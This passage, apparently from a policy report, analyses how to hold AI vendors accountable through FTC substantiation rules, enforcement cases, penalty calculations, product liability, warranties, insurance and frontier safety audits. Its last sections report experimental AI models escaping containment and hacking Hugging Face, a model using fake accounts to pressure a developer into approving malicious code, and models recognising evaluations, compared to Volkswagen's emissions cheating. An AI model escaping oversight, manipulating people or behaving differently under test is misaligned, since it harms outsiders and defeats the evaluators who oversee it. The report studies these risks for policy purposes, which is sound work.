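A second tester should repeat a random sample of the certifier's tests without notice. This should be easier for AI than for factories, where pollution can change between visits. If the vendor keeps the certified version available, the second tester can give it the same questions. Some tests should go through ordinary customer accounts, so the vendor can't reserve its best service for the certifier.

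The certifier should publish exact scores, refusals and withdrawn certificates. Buyers could then see whether it ever turns anyone away, and a vendor couldn't take a failed product to another certifier without buyers being able to find out. In a voluntary scheme, the risk of a published failure would discourage weaker vendors from applying, so publication works best where certification is compulsory or where buyers treat a missing certificate as a bad sign.

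A certifier that ignores clear warning signs should have to compensate the people its work was meant to protect, and should carry insurance to cover this. Making it pay for every failure of a certified product would turn it into an insurer and might lead it to refuse risky but useful products. The PIP case shows that courts can make this distinction, but it doesn't show that liability makes certifiers more careful. TÜV's liability became final in France 13 years after the fraud came to light, and a threat that distant may have little effect on an auditor deciding whether to investigate further.

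## Penalties for unsupported claims

Patients could sue PIP's certifier only after the implants had reached them. US advertising law lets a regulator act much earlier, because a company breaks the law by making a factual claim without evidence, even if the claim has hurt no one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has applied this rule to several AI products since 2024, and in 2026 it began investigating the largest developers.

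### What a seller needs before making a claim

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, and usually presumes the same of claims about safety, cost and effectiveness. The agency doesn't have to show that the claim deceived anybody.

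The FTC's policy on advertising evidence requires sellers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A seller who advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. For other claims, the amount of evidence required depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

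Under this rule, a vendor that advertises 98 percent accuracy without testing anything breaks the law when it runs the ad, even if a later test confirms the figure. In that case, though, the FTC would often decide not to sue.

The rule suits credence goods because it doesn't depend on buyers noticing a problem. A hospital would need a $1.5 million trial to confirm that a note-writing system fails only once in 100,000 cases, but the FTC can ask the vendor for its evidence. If the vendor has graded 300 notes and found no failures, that evidence supports a claim of about 1 failure in 100. The advertised figure is then unsupported, whatever the true rate is, and the FTC can establish this without testing the system or finding an injured patient.

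The FTC's policy separates goods much as Nelson did. When a product is cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, the agency looks closely before suing, because a seller who wants repeat business has little reason to lie. By that reasoning, it should worry more about a claim about an AI system's failure rate than a claim about a chatbot's tone.

Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standards for how much evidence an AI claim needs are still developing, but will probably require information about how the developer trained and tested the model. A vendor that tested its model on 200 easy cases might sincerely believe that it has a reasonable basis for its claim.

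### Claims that a test could disprove

The FTC generally ignores claims about taste or feel, and exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. The maker of the stomach remedy in Nelson's example could therefore call it the most soothing on the market with little legal risk, and an AI vendor can call its assistant delightful. But a vendor that calls its assistant "98 percent accurate" has made a claim that a test could disprove.

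Many slogans are hard to classify as either harmless praise or factual claims. The FTC once rejected a seller's argument that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was harmless praise, because the phrase appeared among other gross exaggerations and made them more believable. An opinion can also break the rule if the seller doesn't honestly hold it or if customers reasonably take it as a statement of fact.

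When a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. This could matter for a phrase such as "hallucination-free citations", since a lawyer may reasonably expect a cited case to support the point as well as exist. The FTC judges a claim by how its target audience understands it, so the test would be what lawyers take the phrase to mean, and a definition in fine print might not protect the vendor.

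### What regulators have done about AI claims

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC treated this as a factual claim that the service could replace a human lawyer. It alleged that the company had never tested whether the service could do so and had hired no lawyers to check its legal features. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Because the case rested on the lack of testing, the FTC did not need to find a customer who had lost in court because of a bad document.

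Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but its actual accuracy was far lower. The FTC's final order requires no payment. The company must keep the evidence for its accuracy claims, email customers about the settlement and file compliance reports for four years. It can still advertise the detector's accuracy if it has evidence when it makes the claim.

IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was among the most accurate on the market. The FTC alleged that it lacked evidence for either claim. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* puts the real number of people at about 100,000, and reports that test results from NIST, the US standards agency, undermined the company's claims.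 A buyer with a large and varied set of photographs could have tested the software for bias, but could not have learned from using it how many faces it was trained on. IntelliVision's settlement restricted its future claims and imposed no fine.

In 2026 the FTC acted against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, which had told small businesses that an AI service called "Active Listening" picked up conversations through smart devices and aimed local ads at the speakers. According to the complaints, the service used no voice data, and the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The advertisers could see how many customers responded, but not how the firms had chosen the audience. The three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August.

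State attorneys general enforce similar laws. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies in 2024 over its advertised rate of severe hallucinations. The company paid no fine, but it must explain what any accuracy measure in its marketing means and how it calculates the figure. This is useful because a vendor can lower its reported rate of "severe" errors by defining them narrowly.

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the investment adviser Delphia $225,000 for saying that its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments. Delphia had admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had never built such a system, but it kept making similar claims until 2023.

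Federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud in April 2025. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines had placed the orders by hand. Shoppers had no reason to suspect this, since the goods arrived whether AI or a person placed the order.

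Apart from Nate, all these cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the regulators' allegations.

### Federal and state enforcement in late 2026

Law firms' counts of the FTC's cases over exaggerated AI claims differ widely. Holland & Knight (2026) counts more than a dozen associated with such claims in 2025 alone, while DLA Piper (2026) counts three between April 2025 and February 2026. The starting dates differ, but the main reason is probably how broadly each firm defines such a case. Many sellers of dubious business opportunities now mention AI somewhere in their pitch, and a broad definition could include the cases against them.

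In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to review its investigations and past orders, and to seek changes to orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. But the agency kept bringing cases about false advertising. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in April 2026 that these cases encourage growth in the AI market, DLA Piper reports. Economists could agree, since false claims make buyers doubt true ones.

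Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement has staff looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

The FTC's view of deception can also conflict with state law. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the agency warned in a proposed policy statement that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and elsewhere. A vendor could then face FTC action for changes it made to avoid state penalties.

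### How large a penalty would have to be

A company that cares only about money will make a false claim if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. To deter the claim, the penalty *F* must satisfy

*F* > *G* / *p*

where *G* is the gain and *p* the chance of being caught and penalized. If a false claim earns $5 million and the chance is 5 percent, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. If the regulator also takes back the $5 million whenever it catches the company, the penalty on top must exceed $95 million.

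The next table reverses the calculation and shows the largest gain that each actual payment would deter if companies expected a 5 percent chance of having to pay.

| Case | Amount paid | Largest gain deterred at a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cox Media Group and partners | $930,000 | $46,500 |
| Delphia | $225,000 | $11,250 |
| DoNotPay | $193,000 | $9,650 |
| Air AI | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| Workado, IntelliVision and Pieces | Nothing | Nothing |

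The 5 percent is an assumption, and the table leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and lost customers. For a small company, an email telling every customer that its accuracy figure was unsupported may hurt more than the payment. Even so, these sums look far too small to deter a company that expects to gain millions.

Limits on the FTC's powers partly explain the small payments. According to DLA Piper, to get money from Cox without a settlement, the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then file a second case in federal court. Once an order is in place, the FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. Even at that maximum, a $100 million penalty would require almost 1,900 violations. The agency can also send companies a formal notice of practices it has already found unlawful, which exposes them to civil penalties if they knowingly engage in those practices. Its *Notice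 of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* covers objective claims made without a reasonable basis.

Some companies could not pay a large penalty. The FTC alleged that Air AI made millions of dollars by misleading small businesses about how much they would earn and whether they could get refunds. The settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but CFO Dive reports that the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. With a 5 percent chance of being penalized, the full $18 million would have deterred a gain of up to $900,000. But no fine deters people who expect to have spent the money before the regulator acts. Criminal charges, such as those against Nate's founder, may work better on them because people who can't pay a fine can still be sent to prison.

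A higher chance of detection would also reduce the penalty needed. At 50 percent, a $10 million penalty is enough to deter the $5 million claim. The reasonable-basis rule makes detection fairly easy, so the FTC could pick AI vendors at random and ask each for the evidence behind one advertised number. The FTC used to send whole industries the same demand for evidence, but stopped in the 1980s after concluding that these rounds were costly and achieved little more than individual investigations. A request about a single number should be a much smaller burden, particularly if the vendor already has its test results on file.

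### Statements about safety

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026). *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation also covers METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

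On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News. According to one unnamed source cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. It has made no finding against either company, and a demand for documents does not mean it will.

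If the FTC had both marketing materials and incident records, it could compare what a developer told customers with what the developer's staff knew. This would apply the reasonable-basis rule to safety assurances, which must meet a strict standard. Under the FTC's notice, a claim about a product's safety features needs scientific evidence from qualified people, using methods that their profession generally accepts as reliable. A developer can probably meet this standard for a statement such as "the model refused 99 percent of the dangerous requests in our test", but would find it much harder for "the model is safe", because no method of measuring the chance of a catastrophe is generally accepted as reliable.

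Materiality may be harder to establish. The FTC protects consumers, and a person choosing a chatbot may not care much whether an unreleased model could attack another company's servers. The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair but not deceptive, and that authority might fit such incidents better.

States have also gone to court over safety. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging that its safety measures were inadequate. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

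California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also be truthful about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

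SB 53 doesn't require customers to have relied on the statement, so it avoids the FTC's problem with materiality to consumers. It covers exaggerated safety as well as exaggerated danger, which interests Ferguson. He has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would shut out smaller competitors. But SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer with little evidence could argue that its optimism was reasonable given how little anyone knows, whereas the FTC, under its rule, would ask what evidence the developer had.

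The penalties are modest. Only the state attorney general can seek them, and only from the large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. With a 5 percent chance of detection, that penalty would deter violations that gain the company up to $50,000.

### Whether companies would simply say less

A company that fears penalties can stop publishing numbers and replace "98 percent accurate" with "outstanding accuracy", a vague claim that no test can disprove. If the 98 percent figure was true, buyers lose useful information.

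Regulators' mistakes make this worse. In the earlier example, suppose the regulator catches 5 percent of dishonest vendors but also wrongly penalizes 1 percent of honest ones. Lying then raises a vendor's risk of being penalized by only four percentage points, so the penalty needed to deter a $5 million lie rises to $125 million. An honest vendor faces an expected cost of $1.25 million for publishing a true figure. If publishing the figure would bring in less than that, the vendor is better off not publishing it.

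The reasonable-basis rule should reduce such mistakes, because it depends on the evidence the vendor had when it made the claim. A vendor with a sound test on file has a good defense even if its product later fails through bad luck. The rule also allows a company that can't afford to test 300,000 cases to make a more modest claim, such as that reviewers found no severe errors in 3,000. That is more useful to a buyer than an unsupported claim that severe errors occur in 1 in 100,000 cases.

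Vague claims may also hurt the vendor. By the unraveling argument, buyers should grow suspicious of a vendor that gives no numbers, though many won't notice the omission. No one seems to have measured whether penalties have made AI advertising more accurate or merely vaguer. A researcher could find out by comparing archived marketing pages from before and after the FTC's cases.

Lawmakers can keep vendors from retreating into vague claims by making some statements compulsory. If every vendor of legal research tools had to publish its error rate on a common test, penalties could discourage false reporting without giving vendors a reason to stay silent. SB 53 does something similar for catastrophic risk by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. Developers can still word these documents cautiously, and one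 that describes its safeguards in detail gives the attorney general more statements to challenge than one that writes in generalities. The good-faith exemption reduces that disadvantage but also makes the rule easier to evade.

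## Liability, warranties, insurance and payment by result

A vendor may have to pay for harm its product caused even if it advertised nothing, whereas penalties for false claims depend on what the vendor said. Legal liability can make up for the buyer's lack of knowledge, because a seller who must cover the buyer's losses loses money on a bad product even if the buyer couldn't have recognized it. In the laboratory, a computer enforced this rule perfectly, but in court the injured person has to prove that the product failed and that the failure caused the harm. This is hardest when customers can't see the failure.

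### What a low chance of proof does to the incentive

Suppose an AI vendor can spend $60,000 a year on extra testing, which would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million accident at a customer's business from 10 percent to 2 percent. Testing reduces the expected loss by $80,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so a vendor that always has to compensate victims will do it. If victims win compensation only with probability *q*, testing saves the vendor $80,000 × *q*, which exceeds the $60,000 cost only if *q* is above 75 percent.

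Several things have to go right for the victim. If the customer notices 60 percent of accidents, traces half of those to the AI system and wins half of those cases, *q* is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. A vendor with few assets or a favorable contract has even less to fear than its chance of losing in court suggests:

| What the vendor pays after an accident | What testing saves it per year | Does it spend $60,000 on testing? |
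|---|---|---|
| The full $1 million, always | $80,000 | Yes |
| The full $1 million, in 15% of cases | $12,000 | No |
| $500,000, always, because it has no more money | $40,000 | No |
| $50,000, always, because the contract sets that limit | $4,000 | No |

As with fines, a larger payment (here almost seven times the loss) could offset the low chance in the second case, but compensation is normally limited to the loss.

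A rule that holds only careless vendors liable changes the threshold. A vendor that has tested owes nothing, so testing saves it $100,000 × *q* and is worth its cost once *q* is above 60 percent. But the victim must also prove carelessness, which lowers *q*.

In Zhang and colleagues' two-vendor model, liability has an ambiguous effect on whether only one vendor offers the reliable system, partly because strong liability can push the second vendor to upgrade too. The model also takes the expected liability payment as given, but that payment is zero for an error that nobody ever notices.

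### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs earlier products. The new directive lists software as a product, and its preamble includes software that customers use over the internet. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and they can't contract out of that liability with the injured person.

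Chambers' *Defective by Design* notes that manufacturers' better information has long held back claims. The directive responds with a right to evidence and several presumptions, all of which the company may rebut:

| Claimant's difficulty | What the court does |
|---|---|
| The evidence is in the company's files | Orders disclosure if the claim is plausible, while protecting trade secrets |
| The company fails to disclose it | Presumes that the product was defective |
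| The technology makes proof excessively difficult | Presumes a defect, a causal link or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely |
| The defect is proven but its link to the harm isn't | Presumes the link if such a defect typically causes such harm |

In the earlier example, suppose these rules raised the chance of tracing an accident and the chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent each. The overall chance of compensation would rise from 15 to about 49 percent, but the vendor still wouldn't test, mainly because 40 percent of the accidents go unnoticed.

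The directive also covers less than a buyer might expect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so an inaccurate product is not necessarily defective. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. A patient harmed because an AI-written note listed the wrong drug might have a claim, but a law firm that lost a client over a case that an AI invented would not. The preamble says that information is not a product, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is a defect in software or merely bad information.

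Courts must consider how the company presented the product, so a company that advertises exceptional safety may raise the standard it has to meet. That would give it a reason not to exaggerate. But a company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense could matter a great deal for rare AI failures, although member states may restrict it.

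The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made cases based on a company's fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while center-right members said the AI Act was enough. One Green member wants the rules to cover testing and development. The present directive probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's experimental models broke into its systems, since the models weren't on the market and the victim was a company. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian member Brando Benifei also discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among the several companies behind one AI product.

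### Routes through the American courts

The United States has no comparable federal law, so claimants combine older laws. Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 has ten counts and relies on the first four routes below, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

| Route | What the claimant must show, roughly | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
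| Strict product liability | A defective product caused harm | Courts have often treated software as a service |
| Negligence | The company caused harm by failing to take reasonable care | Proving the cause, and what the company could foresee |
| Misrepresentation or deceptive practices | The company made misleading statements | Vague statements are hard to disprove |
| Public nuisance | The company interfered with rights the public shares | Few courts have applied this to software |
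| Contract or warranty | The company broke a promise | The contract may promise very little |

Courts have begun to treat some AI software as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbot. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court in Florida rejected the company's blanket argument about software in 2025 and let her claim of defective design proceed. The court did not decide whether the design was defective. The lawyers Berbari and Laws see a wider shift in recent cases, but according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), it is still unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models.

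Negligence claims will probably depend on causation. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Even with a complete transcript of the conversations, the court would still have to decide whether he would have acted anyway.

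Congress may change these rules. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would apply product-liability ideas to AI. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) points out that President Trump's order against state AI regulations leaves ordinary lawsuits available.

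### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove public nuisance, California will have to show, roughly, that OpenAI knowingly helped create a substantial and unreasonable danger to the public.

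Foreseeability is therefore central. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", based mostly on OpenAI's conduct. It alleges that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew its models could behave destructively, yet deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

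The complaint compares the safeguards OpenAI promised with its actual practice. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The company also told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports.

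In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. If other labs have the same problem, OpenAI might find it easier to show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but the danger would also have been easier to foresee. No court has ruled on the allegations.

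The case avoids some of the usual problems of proof because the attack left evidence and the state doesn't need to find a customer who relied on a safety claim and lost money. Private plaintiffs suing under the same law generally must show that they lost money or property. That may be an obstacle for the four nonprofits that sued five AI developers in the same court four days earlier, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

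The state still depends on OpenAI's records. The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A company that expects its warnings and incident logs to appear in court may also write fewer of them, so punishing companies for poor monitoring matters as much as punishing them for dangers they knew about.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost them $400,000 in total. Counting one per misled user would make the total much larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost it far more than $400,000.

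### What a warranty tells the buyer

A vendor can also accept liability voluntarily. A warranty is a promise to pay or repair if the product fails, and it costs the maker of a poor product more than the maker of a good one.

Suppose a good system fails 2 percent of its customers each year and a poor one fails 20 percent. A warranty that pays $500 per failure costs the good vendor $10 per customer and the poor vendor $100. If buyers pay an extra $50 for the warranty, the good vendor gains $40 per customer and the poor one loses $50. Only the good vendor offers the warranty, so buyers can tell which system is better without testing either.

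A warranty helps customers tell good vendors from poor ones only if they can prove most failures. Suppose a vendor can charge $50 more with a warranty. If customers can prove one failure in five, the warranty costs the good vendor $2 and the poor one $20, so both gain by offering it. The poor vendor loses money on it only if customers can prove more than half of the failures. A warranty also gives customers less reason to be careful. A hospital that will be compensated for errors in AI-written notes may read them less closely, which is a legitimate reason for vendors to limit what they promise.

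AI contracts mostly protect the vendor. In 2025, Stanford Law School's CodeX center published figures from TermScout, a contract analysis company, showing that 88 percent of AI vendors cap their own liability while 38 percent cap their customers'. A common cap is the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, however large the loss. Caps are common in other software contracts too, so they don't show that AI vendors expect their products to fail.

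Vendors make firmer promises about some risks. Since 2023 Microsoft has offered, subject to conditions, to defend business customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over what the software writes. Both sides can see a copyright lawsuit, but a wrong answer may go unnoticed or lead to a dispute about whether it was wrong.

Liability for losses from AI agents is harder to assign. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from an AI agent. The EU directive wouldn't change this, since it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

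### When developers and their customers share the cost of safety

Many people use AI through a business that has built its product on another company's model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that licenses its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then add their own safety work and compete for customers. If a firm's chatbot causes an accident, only that firm pays.

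Both sides improve safety by collecting training examples, but a firm's own examples suit its task better. If the developer collects *n* examples, they are worth *n*^ρ of the firm's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each firm then adds just enough to reach a target:

*k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce, *A* is how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of an example, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as examples accumulate. With ρ = 0.5, β = 1 and *bA*/λ = 10,000, the target is 100:

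| Developer's examples | Worth to each firm | Firm adds | Total safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

Up to a point, extra work by the developer saves its customers money without making their products safer. Higher fines for accidents raise the target, which doubles to 200 if the fines quadruple *b*.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer, however, may spend too little, because its work helps every firm but bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. The firms would collectively gain by paying it to do more, but separate negotiations over fees don't produce that payment.

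In the model, if lawmakers move part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer, safety doesn't change because the developer raises its fee by the same amount. If the developer takes over $4 of a firm's expected accident cost, it charges that firm $4 more. Adding new liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost may reduce safety spending by making AI less profitable for everyone.

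That result depends on both sides knowing how much safety each dollar buys. A travel agency that can't tell whether the developer did its safety work won't pay more for it, so making the developer liable could matter a great deal. The model also excludes catastrophic risks, for which the developer might be unable to pay.

### Insurers that test before they pay

An insurer has a better reason to test AI systems than a certifier whose fee doesn't depend on being right. Suppose a policy covers a $2 million loss that a careful vendor has a 1 percent chance of causing each year and a careless vendor has a 5 percent chance of causing. Charging a careless vendor the careful vendor's price costs the insurer an average of $80,000 a year. A $15,000 test that reliably tells them apart is worthwhile if at least 19 percent of applicants are careless. For a policy with a tenth of the coverage, the test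 would never be worthwhile, and the insurer would do better to charge everyone more or refuse AI risks.

The reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a company that evaluates AI models, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and the policy can cover losses if the model later performs below the expected level. This gives Armilla a direct interest in assessing the model accurately, but the policy might not pay out if the model was always bad at something nobody measured.

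Other insurers have moved to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI. A business can't assume that its ordinary policy covers a chatbot's mistakes.

Rare failures are hard to price because insurers have few claims to learn from. After ten years without an accident, an insurer can conclude only that the yearly chance of one is probably below 26 percent. Insurers can often manage this uncertainty by covering many customers, but this works only if the customers don't all have accidents at once.

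If an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million in a given year, it expects to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than 1 year in 500. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years but $10 billion in 1 year out of 1,000, on average. Premiums based on the average payout would not keep it solvent. The insurer can limit each payment or the total, but then the customers or the public bear the rest, and the insurer has less reason to test for the worst failures.

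### Paying only for results

Buyers can avoid some of these problems by paying only when the AI completes the task. When Intercom launched its customer-service agent Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each conversation the agent resolved. The vendor pays for the computing, so it gains nothing from padding answers or inflating a token count. The fee resembles the single price under the standard model's liability rule, except that buyers in that model can see whether their problem was solved.

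Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. The second part is convenient, since few people bother to confirm anything, but it also counts people who gave up. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop:

| What happened | Conversations | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fin solved the problem | 500 | $495 |
| The customer believed a wrong answer | 100 | $99 |
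| The customer gave up | 100 | $99 |
| A human employee took over | 300 | $0 |

In this invented example, the shop pays $693, of which $198 is for problems that Fin didn't solve. The vendor could earn more by making it harder for customers to reach a human.

The shop can look for customers who gave up by checking who writes again within a week. Wrong answers that customers believed are harder to find, because somebody who knows the right answer has to read the conversations. Grading a random 200 of the 700 billed conversations would estimate the share actually solved to within about 6 percentage points. A contract could let the buyer or an independent reviewer do this and adjust the bill, so the vendor doesn't make the final decision about its own success. But a buyer who decides alone has an incentive to call good work a failure and pay less.

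Payment by result also does little about expensive mistakes. If Fin wrongly promises a customer a $400 refund, the vendor loses at most its 99-cent fee under this pricing. A vendor that can choose its tasks may also avoid difficult ones, as the New York hospitals avoided very sick patients. A buyer who worries mainly about rare but costly errors would benefit more from a warranty that covers the loss than from a refund of the fee, provided somebody notices the error.

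## Safety assurances and audits of frontier AI developers

A warranty can compensate a shop when its chatbot wrongly promises a refund, but no payment could make up for a disaster that killed thousands of people. The public therefore needs to know in advance whether a developer's safety assurance is true. Buyers can't find out by using the product, and the companies with the most capable models, known as frontier developers, keep much of the evidence to themselves.

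### Why safety is harder to check than performance

A buyer can estimate a system's accuracy from a few hundred graded cases, but an unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to count, so developers reason about the steps that would lead to one. In an invented example, a developer estimates a 5 percent chance that its model has a dangerous hidden aim, a 10 percent chance that such a model could act on it unnoticed, and a 20 percent chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.1 percent. If each estimate is three times too low, the risk is 2.7 percent, or 27 times as high. The calculation also assumes the three steps are unrelated, but a model that can hide its aims from testers is probably good at getting around safeguards too.

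The evidence for such estimates includes training methods, security arrangements and records of what models have done inside the company. Publishing it could help competitors or attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone can't create well-founded trust, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. A tester with an ordinary customer account can catch a reseller substituting a cheaper model, but learns little about a model the developer runs only in-house.

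Many of the people at risk from frontier AI aren't customers of its developers. Hugging Face hadn't bought the experimental OpenAI models that broke into its systems. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code. The developer was a real person, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

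Customers have little reason to pay for the safety of outsiders. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and its million customers would together bear 1 percent of that damage. Removing the risk is worth $1 million a year to society but only one cent a year to each customer. Even customers who could recognize the safer model would pay little more for it.

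### When a model suspects a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met emissions limits only in laboratory tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars' software detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by driving some of the cars with measuring equipment on board.

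AI models are also increasingly able to recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat, whereas an AI model could learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, as Anthropic asks its models to do. The 96 percent figure therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything, but it makes the model's good behavior in tests less reassuring.

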